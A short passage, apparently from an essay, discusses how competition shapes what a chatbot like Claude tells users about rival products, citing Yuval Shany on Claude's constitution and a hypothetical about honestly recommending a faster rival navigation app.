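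Competition also affects what a chatbot tells users about the alternatives. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany notes that Anthropic's document avoids possible conflicts between Claude's loyalty to the company and its commitment to being a trustworthy source of information, such as when a user wants to compare Claude with competing systems. Suppose Claude followed the coin rule and a driver asked whether another app would get her to work faster. The honest answer would be yes, by 5 minutes on average. Claude could add that if everyone switched, everyone's drive would take 60 minutes.
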